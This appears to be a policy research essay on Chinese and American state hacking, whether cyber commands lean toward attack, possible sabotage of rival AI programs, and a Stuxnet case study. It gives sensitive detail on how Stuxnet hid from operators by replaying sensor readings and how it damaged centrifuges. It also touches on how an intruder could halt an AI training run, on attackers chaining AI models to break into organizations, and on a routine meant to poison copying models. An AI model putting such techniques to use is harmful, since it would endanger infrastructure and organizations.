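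The Justice Department seized the internet domains behind QScan and QTRouter and said this had made both inoperable, MeriTalk reported. Washington had already disrupted two other such Chinese networks since December 2023. One served Volt Typhoon, and the other, described in the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet*, had more than 200,000 devices. The effect of the latest seizure may not last. Uren notes that a sister of the Volt Typhoon network has since more than doubled in size. Ferren, Segal and Doshi say in *The Cyber Gap* that American offensive operations as a whole have interrupted individual Chinese campaigns without doing much to reduce China's capacity.

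### Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

US agencies regard the Chinese campaign Volt Typhoon as pre-positioning. A separate Chinese campaign, Salt Typhoon, entered phone companies, and most analysts believe its purpose was to spy.

The location of some of Volt Typhoon's targets strengthens the agencies' case. The first public American warning, in May 2023, covered networks in the United States and on Guam, the Pacific island whose bases would matter in a war over Taiwan. The Department of Defense thinks the intrusions are probably meant to weaken American support for Taiwan in such a crisis and slow US mobilization. It estimates that China could already cause localized damage, such as shutting down a gas pipeline for days or weeks.

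A later leak shows that some part of the Chinese state rehearses attacks of this kind. The Record's *Leaked technical documents show China rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbors' critical infrastructure* describes files from a developer's infected computer about a training system called Expedition Cloud. The system copies the power and transport networks of China's "main operational opponents in the South China Sea and Indochina directions". A reconnaissance group maps the copy, then an attack group uses the map, and the software records every step so that the groups can repeat and improve the operation. The exercise has no role for defenders. Outside specialists were highly confident that the files were authentic, but they couldn't tell whether the PLA, the MSS or the police had ordered the system. The files don't concern American networks, so they support the US reading of Volt Typhoon only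 indirectly.

Beijing publicly denies that Volt Typhoon works for the Chinese state. In 2024 China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center claimed that the group was a ransomware gang and that American agencies had invented the link to Beijing to win bigger budgets. But *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024, Chinese officials made indirect remarks that the Americans present took as an admission and as a warning about Taiwan.

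If the Americans understood those remarks correctly, the access is also useful in peacetime. Ferren, Segal and Doshi argue that China wants it both for leverage now and for disruption in a war. But leverage requires the other side to know about the threat, and Volt Typhoon's hackers worked hard to stay hidden. So wartime disruption was probably the original purpose, and Beijing may have found a second use for the intrusions after Washington exposed them.

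Salt Typhoon became public in the fall of 2024. The hackers collected call records, reached the systems that phone companies use for court-ordered wiretaps and targeted the phones of people in that year's presidential campaigns. All of this has obvious intelligence value. An article in War on the Rocks compares the campaign with two other large thefts of government information, the 2015 theft of federal personnel records and Russia's later SolarWinds operation. Recorded Future (2022) had already found that Chinese spies favor telecom networks because from there they can collect data on many more specific targets.

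The companies involved in Salt Typhoon also suggest that it is the work of China's Ministry of State Security (MSS) and its suppliers. The Pentagon attributes the campaign to a Chinese cybersecurity firm. DomainTools' *Inside Salt Typhoon* identifies one linked company, Sichuan Juxinhe, as a likely MSS front, and the QTFY advisory says that another, Sichuan Zhixin Ruijie, had done business with an MSS unit.

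*A Widening Chinese Challenge in Cyberspace* (Amy McAuliffe and James Mulvenon, Statecraft & Strategy, 2026) cites both Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon as evidence that China has moved from espionage toward operations with strategic effects. Volt Typhoon supports that argument much better than Salt Typhoon does. The public evidence about Salt Typhoon concerns what the hackers took, and none of it shows them preparing to turn anything off, though a government at war might well want to use such access to shut down its enemy's phone network.

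China denies that its government carries out any such operations. After Britain accused Chinese companies of assisting attacks on critical infrastructure, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said Beijing "stands against hacking and fights such activities in accordance with the law". Most governments deny their espionage. The i-Soon and Expedition Cloud files make such a broad denial hard to believe, but they don't show what any particular intrusion was for.

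### Who can order disruption

China publishes no equivalent of the American statutes on military cyber operations, and outsiders have seen no Chinese counterpart to Obama's leaked directive. The best evidence is in PLA textbooks and articles. Buchanan and Cunningham found that writings from around the time of the 2015–16 reforms stressed "unified command" over cyber attack, defense and espionage, including work by organizations outside the PLA. They think one purpose of the merger was to let top leaders prevent accidental or unauthorized attacks. In 2016 an unnamed expert at the PLA's Academy of Military Science also called for unified control, warning that an operation could cause escalation if its effects were too strong or too weak.

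The PLA has a practical reason to worry about control over its hackers. A 2013 academy textbook notes that an operator can switch from surveillance to attack by pressing a key. Once hackers are inside a foreign power grid, their orders may be almost all that stops them from damaging it.

Control from the top does not guarantee caution. Buchanan and Cunningham consider it unlikely that the foreign ministry or any other civilian body could veto a military operation, whereas other departments in Washington could do so under Obama. Xi might therefore hear fewer objections than an American president would. They also found little sign that PLA planners worried that a foreign government might mistake Chinese espionage for preparation to attack. They acknowledge that their Chinese sources are old and scarce, and those sources predate the Cyberspace Force's move to direct control by the Central Military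 Commission.

By the spring of 2025, according to the Pentagon, Beijing had detained or suspended several members of the commission in a corruption campaign that also removed dozens of generals. Officers who have seen their superiors removed have good reason to wait for explicit orders, though a few might act aggressively to prove their loyalty. A second article in War on the Rocks cites the Pentagon's report, which concludes that inexperience in combat and the upheaval of the 2024 restructuring probably also limit the PLA's use of cyber operations.

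Control over the contractors looks much weaker, at least over whom they break into, because some hack without orders and find a buyer afterward. The effects can also spread beyond espionage. In early 2021, hackers whom Washington and its allies later linked to the MSS broke into Microsoft Exchange email servers around the world and left back doors that criminals could also use. QTFY used one of the same Exchange flaws that March.

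Contractors that make their money selling information have little to gain from disruption. A company paid for each email account loses its product if it wrecks the mail server, and it risks angering its government customers. But contractors can prepare disruption for someone else. In 2021 QTFY installed remote-control software on energy systems in Taiwan, where the PLA would presumably want access before an invasion. The military could then order an attack using access that a private company had gained years earlier for a different customer.

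### Spying, waiting and acting

The argument's first premise, that cyber forces lean toward action, fits some parts of this system better than others. The ministries and contractors lean heavily toward collecting intelligence. They have many customers and low costs, and scanning another hospital or university takes almost no effort. They probably hack more than China's interests require, since it's hard to see what the country gained from probing a children's hospital. But the excess hacking is spying, which gives little reason to expect sabotage.

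The PLA appears to gain access to networks, keep it and wait. Volt Typhoon may have held back so far out of discipline, or only because there hasn't been a war or severe crisis over Taiwan in which to use its access. If the United States had access to Russian or Chinese power grids and held back, its behavior would look much the same from outside.

China sometimes disrupts foreign computers in peacetime. In March 2015 a huge flood of traffic hit GitHub, the American site where programmers share code, mostly targeting pages that helped Chinese users get around censorship. Researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab and other institutions traced it to a system located alongside China's national internet filter, and concluded that the government was probably responsible. The attack was crude and temporary, and its purpose was censorship, but it shows that Chinese leaders, or officials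 acting for them, have been willing to interfere with a major American technology company when no war was expected.

Chinese military organizations can also create options that their leaders didn't ask for. In a ChinaTalk interview, Fiona Cunningham describes how leaders asked the PLA's missile force in the late 1980s what it would do in a local war. The force, which then had only nuclear weapons, proposed adding conventional missiles, largely to stay relevant. Leaders came to value those missiles after the Taiwan crisis of 1995–96. The Cyberspace Force, newly independent and only one step below Xi in the chain of command, might have a similar incentive to propose operations for a contest over AI. But in Cunningham's account, civilian leaders set nuclear policy, and officers could not change it. A plan to sabotage an American AI laboratory would likely come from the military, but the decision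 to carry out such a provocative operation would probably be Xi's.

### Operations against AI companies

*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026), testimony to a congressional commission, describes several ways China obtains American AI. Chinese companies have smuggled in export-controlled chips worth billions of dollars. The government recruits researchers with money and sometimes with threats. Hackers may also want a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, because anyone who has them and enough suitable chips can run the model.

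In the best-documented theft, which involved no hacking, former Google engineer Linwei Ding stole files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centers while secretly working with Chinese companies. An American jury convicted him in January 2026. Hackers have also targeted American AI and chip companies. OpenAI reported in 2024 that it had blocked emails carrying malicious software, sent to its employees by a group it suspected of being based in China. In February 2024, QTFY scanned an American semiconductor company for vulnerable devices but failed to get in. Both attempts ended too early to show what the hackers would have done once inside.

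In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and uses the answers to train its own model. Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic have all accused Chinese developers of doing this with their models. Distillation requires no intrusion or military hackers, because the developer uses the service as a customer would, though often in breach of its terms. Lohn thinks it is unclear whether American laws on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage prohibit it. Distillation can weaken an American company's market position, but it does not change how the original model works.

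Chinese hackers have also used American models as tools. Lohn describes an attacker who linked about twenty AI models into a system that used familiar techniques to break into real organizations. The victims were those organizations rather than the AI company whose service the attacker used.

There is no publicly known case of China sabotaging an AI company, a training run or an AI data center, though one may have gone undiscovered. Lohn's account of theft and acquisition mentions none. The closest thing to sabotage that Lohn mentions is a defensive routine in code that leaked from Anthropic, an American company, in the spring of 2026. The routine was meant to poison models that tried to copy Anthropic's product. It damages only rivals that train on the company's outputs and doesn't enter anyone's network, but Lohn expects that Beijing noticed it.

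Lohn also offers a reason for China to prefer stealing American AI to sabotaging it. American companies are racing to build the most capable systems, while Chinese companies mostly aim to spread models that are cheap and good enough. On this view, an American lead alarms Beijing less than Washington tends to assume, so Beijing has less reason to take preventive action. Chinese leaders could change their minds quickly if an American model gave the US military a clear advantage, and Lohn says leading models are already starting to provide one in cybersecurity.

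Distillation adds a more immediate reason for restraint, because a Chinese developer that learns from an American model needs that model to keep improving. This reason weakens when American companies keep their best systems to themselves. Lohn told the commission that China would have to steal Anthropic's Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, to learn what it could do, because outsiders could not try it at the time. Chinese developers have no answers to copy from a model like that, so they would lose much less if someone ruined its training run.

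## Do cyber commands have a bias toward action?

Since the 1980s, political scientists have argued that armed forces tend to prefer attack to defense, as much because of their own organizational interests as because of the enemy they face. If this is true, and if it also holds for cyber commands, a government with a large cyber command will receive more proposals for sabotage than its situation warrants. But the theory comes from the study of armies and air forces, and it may not apply to cyber commands, which have at least as much in common with intelligence agencies.

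### Why armed forces might prefer to attack

Three works from 1984 set out the theory that militaries prefer to attack. Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* argues that attacking serves the needs of any large organization. An army that attacks can follow its own plan and make the enemy react, which reduces uncertainty. Offensive operations are also large and complicated, which justifies bigger budgets, and they are hard for civilians to supervise, which protects officers' autonomy. Snyder's *Ideology of the Offensive* blames similar interests for the disastrous attacks of 1914 and concludes that a doctrine can be destabilizing even when the weapons are not. Van Evera's *The Cult of the Offensive* describes how the preference spread through Europe before the First World War, until civilians also assumed that the attacker had the advantage.

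The historical record is more mixed. Posen's own cases include the French army between the world wars, which chose defense. Elizabeth Kier argued in *Imagining War* (1997) that it did so because politicians had cut conscription to one year and French officers didn't believe that short-service soldiers could attack. Officers from another tradition might have drawn a different conclusion, so an organization's culture matters as well as its interests.

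Van Evera came to reject the idea that soldiers want war. In *Militarism* (2001), he argues that armed forces want civilians to pay for military power, not to use it. To get the money, they exaggerate threats, the ease of winning and the advantage of moving first, and civilians who believe them may start a war the officers never wanted. In a rough count of past cases, he found that neither soldiers nor civilians were consistently more hawkish. Israeli officers pressed for war in 1967, but German generals were more cautious than Hitler before 1939, and American officers have been no more hawkish than American civilians since 1945.

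A pattern reported in *Civil-Military Relations and Strategy* (Kimminau, 2001) may explain some of this. Kimminau, an Air Force officer, coded the language of American civilian and military texts on strategy from 1995 to 2000. The military texts favored offense more on average, but only when discussing how to act, while civilian texts favored it more when discussing whether to act. If that holds for AI, the push to sabotage a rival's program would come from politicians, and the cyber command would then argue for a bolder version of the plan.

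In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Sagan accepts that officers may be no keener than civilians on military intervention in general, but he expects them to look more favorably on preventive war. He argues that their profession attracts and trains people who find it natural to think that it is better to fight now than later. They learn to define victory as defeating the enemy, give less weight to diplomatic or moral costs, and leave the aftermath to politicians. Much of this would apply to AI sabotage. An officer ordered to delay a rival's model has a clear task and is not responsible for how the rival behaves over the following five years.

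### Old motives in a new kind of command

Attacking reduces uncertainty much less for hackers than for generals. A cyber operation depends on details of the target that the owner can change at any time, often without knowing that an intruder relied on them. A software update can make the operation fail, which is not a risk for a tank division. The attacker still chooses the moment, and the defender doesn't know who will attack or where. Hear This Idea's *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, an interview with a researcher at ETH Zurich, notes that past operations often look messier and less successful up close than they did in the press.

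Officers may favor offense if they think it works. In *Cult of the Cyber Offensive*, Smythe saw a growing consensus among American military leaders and policymakers that offense has the advantage in cyberspace, and considered this belief mistaken.

The budget motive fits a cyber command better. Many organizations defend American networks, including CISA, the FBI and private security firms, but very few may lawfully attack foreign ones, so offense gives Cyber Command something rare to offer. Van Evera cites a 1971 study by two former Pentagon officials, Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who found that in every year since the Second World War the military had asked for 25 to 35 percent more than the president and Congress thought adequate. Still, a command can win money for capabilities it never uses, as the nuclear forces have for decades.

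The need to retain skilled hackers gives a cyber command a direct reason to operate. According to an article in War on the Rocks, military hackers stay in uniform for the work itself, because offensive hacking has no real legal equivalent in private business. The article warned that they might leave because Cyber Command had too little for them to do. A commander worried about losing them would want to find more missions, but the complaint also suggests that the command was not very active at the time.

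The pursuit of prestige and autonomy can push cyber commands toward either offense or defense. *What Is a Cyber Warrior?* (2021), by the Cornell scholar Rebecca Slayton, describes how military cyber experts started out in a support role, with lower status than the people who did the fighting, and how their leaders campaigned for careers that led to the top. In 2018 Cyber Command became a full combatant command, equal in rank to those that run wars in the Middle East and the Pacific. Being seen as warriors presumably helped cyber experts gain that status. But part of their new authority was defensive, because they could now order fighting units to fix weaknesses in the units' own networks.

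### Expiring access and other pressures

Hackers get into a system through a weakness, such as a software flaw or a stolen password. If the maker fixes the flaw or the owner changes the password, the hackers may lose access, and any tool that depended on that weakness may lose its value. A tool discovered on one system can become useless everywhere. General Paul Nakasone, who led Cyber Command from 2018 to 2024, and his adviser Michael Sulmeyer defended persistent engagement in *Foreign Affairs* partly on the grounds that exposing the malicious software found on hunt-forward missions had protected millions of systems and made that software less useful to adversaries. American tools can also lose their value when they are exposed.

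An invented example shows how the risk of losing access could push a command to act. Suppose it has a 5% chance of losing an access each month, which leaves about a 54% chance of still having it after a year (0.95 to the twelfth power). Suppose also that using the access in a crisis a year from now would be worth three times as much as using it today. If the crisis is certain, waiting is worth about 1.6 times as much as acting now (0.54 times three). If there is only an even chance of a crisis, and the access is worth nothing without one, waiting is worth about 0.8 times as much, so acting now looks better.

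A training run adds another deadline, because nobody can spoil the run once it ends, though an intruder might still tamper with the finished model. Officers who had spent a year getting into the cluster would know roughly when they would lose their chance to sabotage the run. But their access would also have value for spying, which sabotage usually ends.

Expiring access also gives a command a reason to keep breaking in. According to a Morning Star review of Smeets's work, military hackers have to stay constantly engaged in peacetime to be able to act when a war starts. Most of that effort goes into keeping access and replacing what they lose, which leads to many intrusions but not necessarily to any damage.

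Hackers run little personal risk because, unlike pilots, they can't be shot down. According to Otto, Sutton said in September 2026 that using cyber tools to deny data to an enemy would also make American troops safer. The low risk probably appeals more to politicians than to the command. Gavin Wilde's Carnegie Endowment paper on Russia's cyberattacks against Ukraine quotes the political scientist Robert Pape, who studied why leaders keep turning to bombing campaigns that seldom coerce anyone. Pape blamed bureaucratic interests and the political appeal of cheap solutions. Sabotaging a data center remotely would have the same appeal.

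Secrecy protects a cyber command from outside criticism, because outsiders can't criticize a failed operation they have never heard of. Van Evera observes that an organization has more control over debate when the subject is secret and technical, as military hacking is. The first Trump administration withheld its 2018 directive on cyber operations from congressional review, according to Defense Priorities' *Understanding and countering cyber threats*. But secrecy also makes it harder for the command to advertise its successes, and intelligence officers who know about an operation and dislike it can still object.

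Cyber Command's doctrine also makes it easy to mistake activity for success. In its 2018 vision, the command says it succeeds by "seizing the initiative, retaining momentum and disrupting our adversaries' freedom of action", as quoted by AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists. A busy command can nearly always claim initiative and momentum, whether or not anyone is safer. Disrupting adversaries is a real result, but outsiders have little way to check it. Sagan warns of "goal displacement", in which an organization fixates on narrow measures and loses sight of its purpose.

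### Missions, demand and the mandate to prepare

Cyber Command carried out more than 8,000 missions in 2025, 25% more than the year before, and its new director, General Joshua Rudd, expects a higher total for 2026. Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026) reports that Rudd gave Congress these figures without elaborating. The missions were not necessarily all attacks, since the total may include defensive work such as hunt-forward missions.

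The size of the force suggests that most of these missions were small. *Success of Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace* (Healey and Caudill, 2020) puts the force at 133 teams. If the number was similar in 2025, teams averaged about 60 missions each, or more than one a week, while an operation tailored to a single foreign data center could take many months to prepare. The growth in missions may also reflect presidential orders, since the command supported the strikes on Iran that year.

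Sutton said in September 2026 that demand for cyber operations "far exceeds the supply we have". The requests come from commanders elsewhere in the armed forces, who want help with their own plans. This is nearly the opposite of a cyber command searching for ways to use idle weapons. Another article in War on the Rocks complains that control over offensive operations is so centralized that commanders in the field lack the tools they need. The shortage should also make the command more selective, because a team that spends a year inside a Chinese AI cluster can't work on Chinese air defenses during that time. Sutton's remark does fit the theory about budgets, since an official who wants more capabilities has good reason to say that demand is high.

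The most direct claim about AI comes from *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the MAIM proposal, and Adam Khoja, his colleague at the Center for AI Safety. Critics had doubted that governments would have the foresight to act against a rival's AI program. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that a cyber command needs little excuse to develop attacks on AI data centers, because preparing to disrupt a rival's technology is part of its mandate even when the stakes are low.

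They offer no example, but the claim is very plausible as a claim about preparation. The Pentagon's strategy and American law both provide for preparing before a conflict. Such preparation is weak evidence of a desire to attack, because armed forces plan for many wars they never fight. If preparing to disrupt a rival's technology is routine, preparing to disrupt its data centers shows no special eagerness.

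### The competing pull of intelligence

Once hackers disrupt a network, its owner is likely to investigate and shut them out, which ends any spying there. Intelligence officers therefore have a standing reason to oppose sabotage.

In January 2016, Secretary of Defense Ash Carter visited Cyber Command's headquarters and urged it to "intensify the fight" against the Islamic State, according to Ferdinando (2016), *Carter Encourages Cyber Command to Intensify Fight Against ISIL*. The results disappointed him. In *A Lasting Defeat*, published after he left office, Carter wrote that the command never really produced effective weapons or techniques. When it did have something useful, he wrote, the intelligence agencies tended to delay it or try to stop it because they said it would interfere with their collection. He would have understood this if they had been supplying a steady stream of useful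 intelligence, but they weren't. The State Department, meanwhile, got stuck on the diplomatic problems of acting on an internet that runs through many countries.

Carter's account is good evidence that cyber operations were slow and weaker evidence that the command was reluctant, because an eager command could still have poor tools or lose the argument with the intelligence agencies. Carter had also ordered the campaign, which gave him some reason to blame others for its results.

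The military sometimes wins these arguments. Ellen Nakashima reported in *The Washington Post* in 2010 that military hackers had dismantled an online forum two years earlier, over the CIA's objections. The CIA and the Saudi government had set up the forum to watch extremists, but American commanders believed it was helping fighters get into Iraq. The attack also accidentally disrupted more than 300 servers in Saudi Arabia, Germany and Texas. Commanders could argue that leaving the forum alone would cost American soldiers their lives, which they could seldom say about a civilian AI laboratory.

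In the United States, the same officer is responsible for spying and disruption. Rudd heads both the NSA and Cyber Command, so he would have to weigh any success in disrupting a target against the loss of intelligence. That should make him more cautious than a commander with only an attack force. But a shared chief could also speed up an attack by letting the military use access the NSA already has. *Integrating Offensive Cyber Capabilities* describes whether to combine intelligence and military hackers as a key dilemma for states building cyber commands, and notes that theorists have given it little attention. China has put both groups in its Cyberspace Force.

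Habits from intelligence work may also restrain a cyber command. American military cyber organizations drew heavily on signals intelligence and the nuclear forces, where people get used to holding a capability for years without using it. Their early leaders were often publicly skeptical of offense. Scholars still disagree about how much cyber conflict resembles spying. In the Texas National Security Review's *Policy Roundtable*, Jon Lindsay describes it as an intelligence contest, while Fischerkeller and Harknett defend persistent engagement. If Lindsay is right, most people who do this work would rather stay hidden than cause damage.

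The trade-off between sabotage and intelligence collection would be unusually severe when the target is an AI program. A government that fears falling behind needs to know how far its rival has progressed, and covert access to the rival's computing cluster may be its best source. Sabotage could end that access when the government most needs it, and leave the government unsure whether the sabotage worked.

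### Who pushes for more

Much of the pressure for offensive operations has come from civilians. Carter wanted faster attacks on ISIS, Trump and Congress loosened the rules in 2018, and the White House promised still more in its 2026 strategy. Policy institutes have also pushed for more. *McCrary Institute releases paper encouraging a thoughtful strategy for more offensive cyber* (Dillon, 2026) describes a growing conversation in Washington about the need for more offensive capabilities, to which the Auburn University institute was adding its own proposals. In 2020, Healey and Caudill noted that Cyber Command mostly presented persistent engagement as a defensive strategy, while the White House saw it as offensive.

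This fits Kimminau's finding that civilians favor offense more than officers do when deciding whether to act. But the officers also played a part. Cyber Command argued for persistent engagement in its 2018 vision and gained more freedom to operate, as the theory about autonomy would predict.

Persistent engagement is supposed to create enough friction to moderate an adversary's behavior without provoking more attacks. Healey and Caudill worried that if a more traditional general led the command next, he would miss this subtlety and "triple down on aggression". Rudd, who came from special operations and a senior post in the Indo-Pacific, fits their description better than Nakasone, who had spent much of his career in intelligence and cyber operations. There is not yet enough public evidence to tell whether Rudd will act as they feared.

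Heavy activity shows a bias only if it exceeds what serves the national interest, and critics of persistent engagement think it may. Healey and Caudill share Buchanan's concern about misread intrusions, and add that adversaries can't be sure American pressure would stop if they behaved better. On this view, the strategy might work if the United States uses it sparingly in a quiet period, but might provoke a harsh reaction if used on a large scale or in a crisis. The Atlantic Council reports a related worry that increased exploitation of flaws endangers the computer systems everyone depends on.

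Smeets (2019), in *Cyber Command's Strategy Risks Friction With Allies*, points out a problem that debates about escalation had missed. Adversaries often work through computers in friendly countries, so the United States may end up operating in its allies' networks. Healey and Caudill ask how Americans would feel if French hackers took down Russian targets in Wisconsin. Smeets has proposed written agreements with allies on when such operations are acceptable, which would let the United States keep its strategy with less friction.

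Defenders of cyber commands reply that much of the activity is protective. Nakasone and Sulmeyer point to hunt-forward missions. War on the Rocks notes that their approach prioritizes collecting intelligence abroad, which the command can share with other agencies, companies and foreign partners. Chatham House, the London research institute, found no evidence that persistent engagement had contributed to significant instability, though it recorded a French commander's concern about relatively aggressive American operations.

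The Chatham House finding counts against the most dire predictions. It doesn't rule out a bias, because the operations may have been too mild to provoke much, and lost trust among allies wouldn't show up as instability. Public evidence suggests that American cyber forces lean toward breaking into networks and asking for more money and freedom. There is much less evidence that they favor sabotage, and no direct evidence that they want to ruin civilian products in peacetime.

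### How a bias could reach an AI program

Even a modest bias toward action could matter, because officers could argue for sabotage, act under authority they already have, or supply a ready plan when leaders want something done.

Advocates of preventive war have had little success in the United States. In 1950 Major General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's few atomic bomb sites in a week if ordered to. The Air Force suspended him, and President Eisenhower formally rejected preventive war in 1954. Richard Betts, in *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises* (1977), found that military advice influenced presidents most when it opposed using force. A general who proposed sabotaging a Chinese laboratory would probably need a president who already liked the idea. The general might then persuade the president to try to ruin a training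 run instead of briefly interrupting it.

Delegated authority is more likely to lead to accidental damage than to a deliberate campaign, since a plan to sabotage a major AI program would almost certainly still go to the president for approval. But within a standing mission, a team might map a rival's cluster, plant tools for later use or disrupt servers on which foreign hackers were running an AI model. Any of these could go wrong, as the attack on the Saudi forum did. Because the chips in a training run depend on one another, an intruder who crashed a few machines by mistake might halt the whole run, and the owner would have trouble believing it was an accident.

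A bias toward action would most plausibly come from having options ready. A president who learns that a rival's training run will finish in six weeks can choose only among operations that someone began preparing long before. Sagan notes that organizations often accept the first option that is good enough rather than search for the best one. A cyber command that already had access to the cluster, a map of its cooling controls and code tested on a copy could offer such an option immediately. Sutton says her single priority is to give the president and the secretary of defense a more robust set of capabilities, and a staff that took this seriously might prepare the plan as ordinary work, without being eager for a fight.

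Whether such a plan exists would depend on whether anyone had ranked AI laboratories above the military targets that other commanders want covered. If it did exist, its planners would probably be too confident in it, for the reasons Van Evera gives, and a president would have few ways to check their estimate. Some of the officials best able to challenge it would be NSA analysts, who work for the same general as the planners.

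## Stuxnet and the covert sabotage of Iran's enrichment program

Stuxnet was malicious software that broke uranium centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, between about 2007 and 2010. It came from the best-known sabotage plan to reach an American president. The United States and Israel reportedly built it together, but neither has officially admitted this. Outsiders know about it from the code, inspectors' counts of Iran's centrifuges and officials who talked to journalists, and these sources don't always agree.

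### Bush's third option

Iran's secret work at Natanz became public in 2002. Britain, France and Germany negotiated a suspension the next year, but Iran resumed enrichment in 2006, and the UN Security Council imposed its first sanctions that December. The sabotage program, code-named Olympic Games, also dates from 2006, according to *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012). According to SecurityWeek's *Author David Sanger Says President Obama Ordered Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, Vice President Dick Cheney and other hawks wanted President George W. Bush to consider a military strike. But the United States had invaded Iraq three years earlier over weapons that turned out not to exist, so Bush could hardly make the same case against Iran.

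Israel was also pressing to bomb Natanz. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025), drawing on earlier reporting, describes two options open to Bush. He could support an Israeli attack, or he could continue with diplomacy, which might not reassure Israel and might give Iran time to expand. He told his staff he needed a third option. US Strategic Command, which was responsible for nuclear weapons and at that time also for military cyber operations, suggested a cyberattack.

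The NSA wrote the code with Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence unit. The Israelis had good hackers and detailed knowledge of the plant. Sanger reported that American officials also involved them closely to persuade Israel that it didn't need to bomb Natanz itself.

The attackers first had to learn how the plant's controls worked. Sanger's sources described an early program that mapped the control system and sent the results home. American laboratories then tested attacks on centrifuges of the same basic design, which Libya had surrendered when it gave up its own nuclear program. Officials laid the remains of one on a table in the White House Situation Room. Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, inferred similar testing from the code. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) argues that the builders must have used a working set of centrifuges filled with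 real uranium gas, because empty machines behave differently.

Iran kept the control systems at Natanz disconnected from the internet. In 2019 Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported for Yahoo News that an agent recruited by Dutch intelligence had supplied information about the plant and carried an early version of the code inside. If they are right, the operation depended on a spy as well as hackers.

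### What the code did

A gas centrifuge is a tall tube that spins very fast to separate the lighter uranium that reactors and bombs need from the heavier kind. Natanz used the IR-1, which was based on a European design from around 1970. Iran connected the machines with pipes in groups of 164, called cascades, and passed uranium hexafluoride gas through them at very low pressure. IR-1s broke so often that Iranian engineers built an unusual protection system to keep a cascade running when machines failed. When one machine began to shake, valves cut it off from the rest. If the pressure then rose, other valves let gas escape.

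The first known version of Stuxnet attacked this protection system. It was apparently active by late 2007 and affected six of the 18 cascades in a module, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013). According to Langner, the code placed itself between the plant's controllers and its equipment. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop, so the operators saw nothing wrong and the automatic alarms did not go off. It then closed valves at both ends of a cascade, which let gas in but not out, and recalibrated the pressure sensors so that the escape valves stayed shut.

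The rising pressure put extra strain on the spinning rotors. The code monitored the machines and stopped well before the gas turned solid. Solidified gas would have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once, and Iranian engineers examining that much wreckage would have worked out the cause fairly easily. Weakened rotors that broke a few days or weeks later would look like further breakdowns of an unreliable machine.

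In 2009 the attackers switched to a much simpler attack on rotor speed. About once a month, the code took control for less than an hour. In one month it accelerated the rotors from their normal 63,000 revolutions per minute toward 84,600 for fifteen minutes. The next month it slowed them almost to a stop and brought them back up. This cycle took fifty minutes and forced the rotors through speeds at which they vibrate and can crack. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, calculated that fifteen minutes was probably too short for the rotors to reach the top speed, though they might well have broken before reaching it.

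Langner found recorded readings only in the pressure attack, though popular accounts often say they also hid the speed attack. The later speed attack suspended the controller's normal program, so any display connected to it kept showing the last speeds it had received. This disguise was cruder, and anyone in the hall without ear protection could have heard 164 centrifuges slowing down together.

Langner thinks the attackers could have done far more damage and chose not to. In the summer of 2010 Iran had about 4,000 centrifuges running and another 5,000 in stock, so destroying every running machine would have delayed its program by no more than the two years that Langner attributes to Stuxnet. Unexplained breakdowns could delay the program just as long and also make Iran's engineers doubt their own competence. One participant told Sanger the failures were meant to make the Iranians "feel they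 were stupid."

### Spread and discovery

Someone had to install the pressure attack on an engineer's computer or get the engineer to open an infected file. The 2009 version could copy itself across local networks and on USB sticks, using previously unknown flaws in Windows and stolen digital certificates that made it look like legitimate software. Langner suspects that the attackers had lost their direct way into the plant. They infected contractors who worked there, and the contractors carried the code into the plant and to their other customers. It eventually reached roughly 100,000 computers worldwide. VirusBlokAda, a Belarusian antivirus company, found it in June 2010.

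Sanger's sources instead said that a programming error let the code jump from the plant's controllers to an engineer's laptop. Some American officials blamed a change the Israelis had made. Langner calls such a jump technically impossible, because the infected controllers held only the part of the code that attacked centrifuges and nothing that could infect a laptop. His own explanation fits the software better. The code also reported the address and name of each computer it infected, so its builders must have expected it to spread.

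By then Barack Obama was president. He had inherited the program, expanded it in his first months in office, and, according to Sanger, chose to accelerate it even after the code had escaped. Officials had discussed shutting the program down, but the attackers could only have stopped sending new versions, because the code had no command for removing itself from a controller.

Lennart Maschmeyer, a political scientist whose work Aanonsen discusses, argues that hackers who want more speed, damage or control in an operation have to give up some of the other two. Stuxnet fits this fairly well. It was slow and did limited damage while its builders controlled it tightly, and they lost control of where it went once they let it spread by itself.

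### A thousand centrifuges and more uranium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, counted the centrifuges at Natanz every few months throughout the operation. Albright and colleagues concluded from its reports that Iran replaced about 1,000 IR-1 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, out of a peak of 8,692 installed. Most of the visible problems were in one module, A26, which had 18 cascades.

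| Date | Cascades enriching uranium | Under vacuum but not enriching | Disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 12, 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| November 2, 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| January 31, 2010 | 6 | 1 | 11 |
| May 24, 2010 | 6 | 7 | 5 |

In normal use, up to 10% of IR-1 centrifuges failed each year. Even if every installed machine had been running, that would have meant at most about 870 failures a year, so a loss of around 1,000 in a few months needs explaining. The frequencies in Stuxnet's code suggest that Natanz was the target. The code's normal frequency matched the IR-1's, and its top frequency was close to the point at which the aluminum rotor would fly apart.

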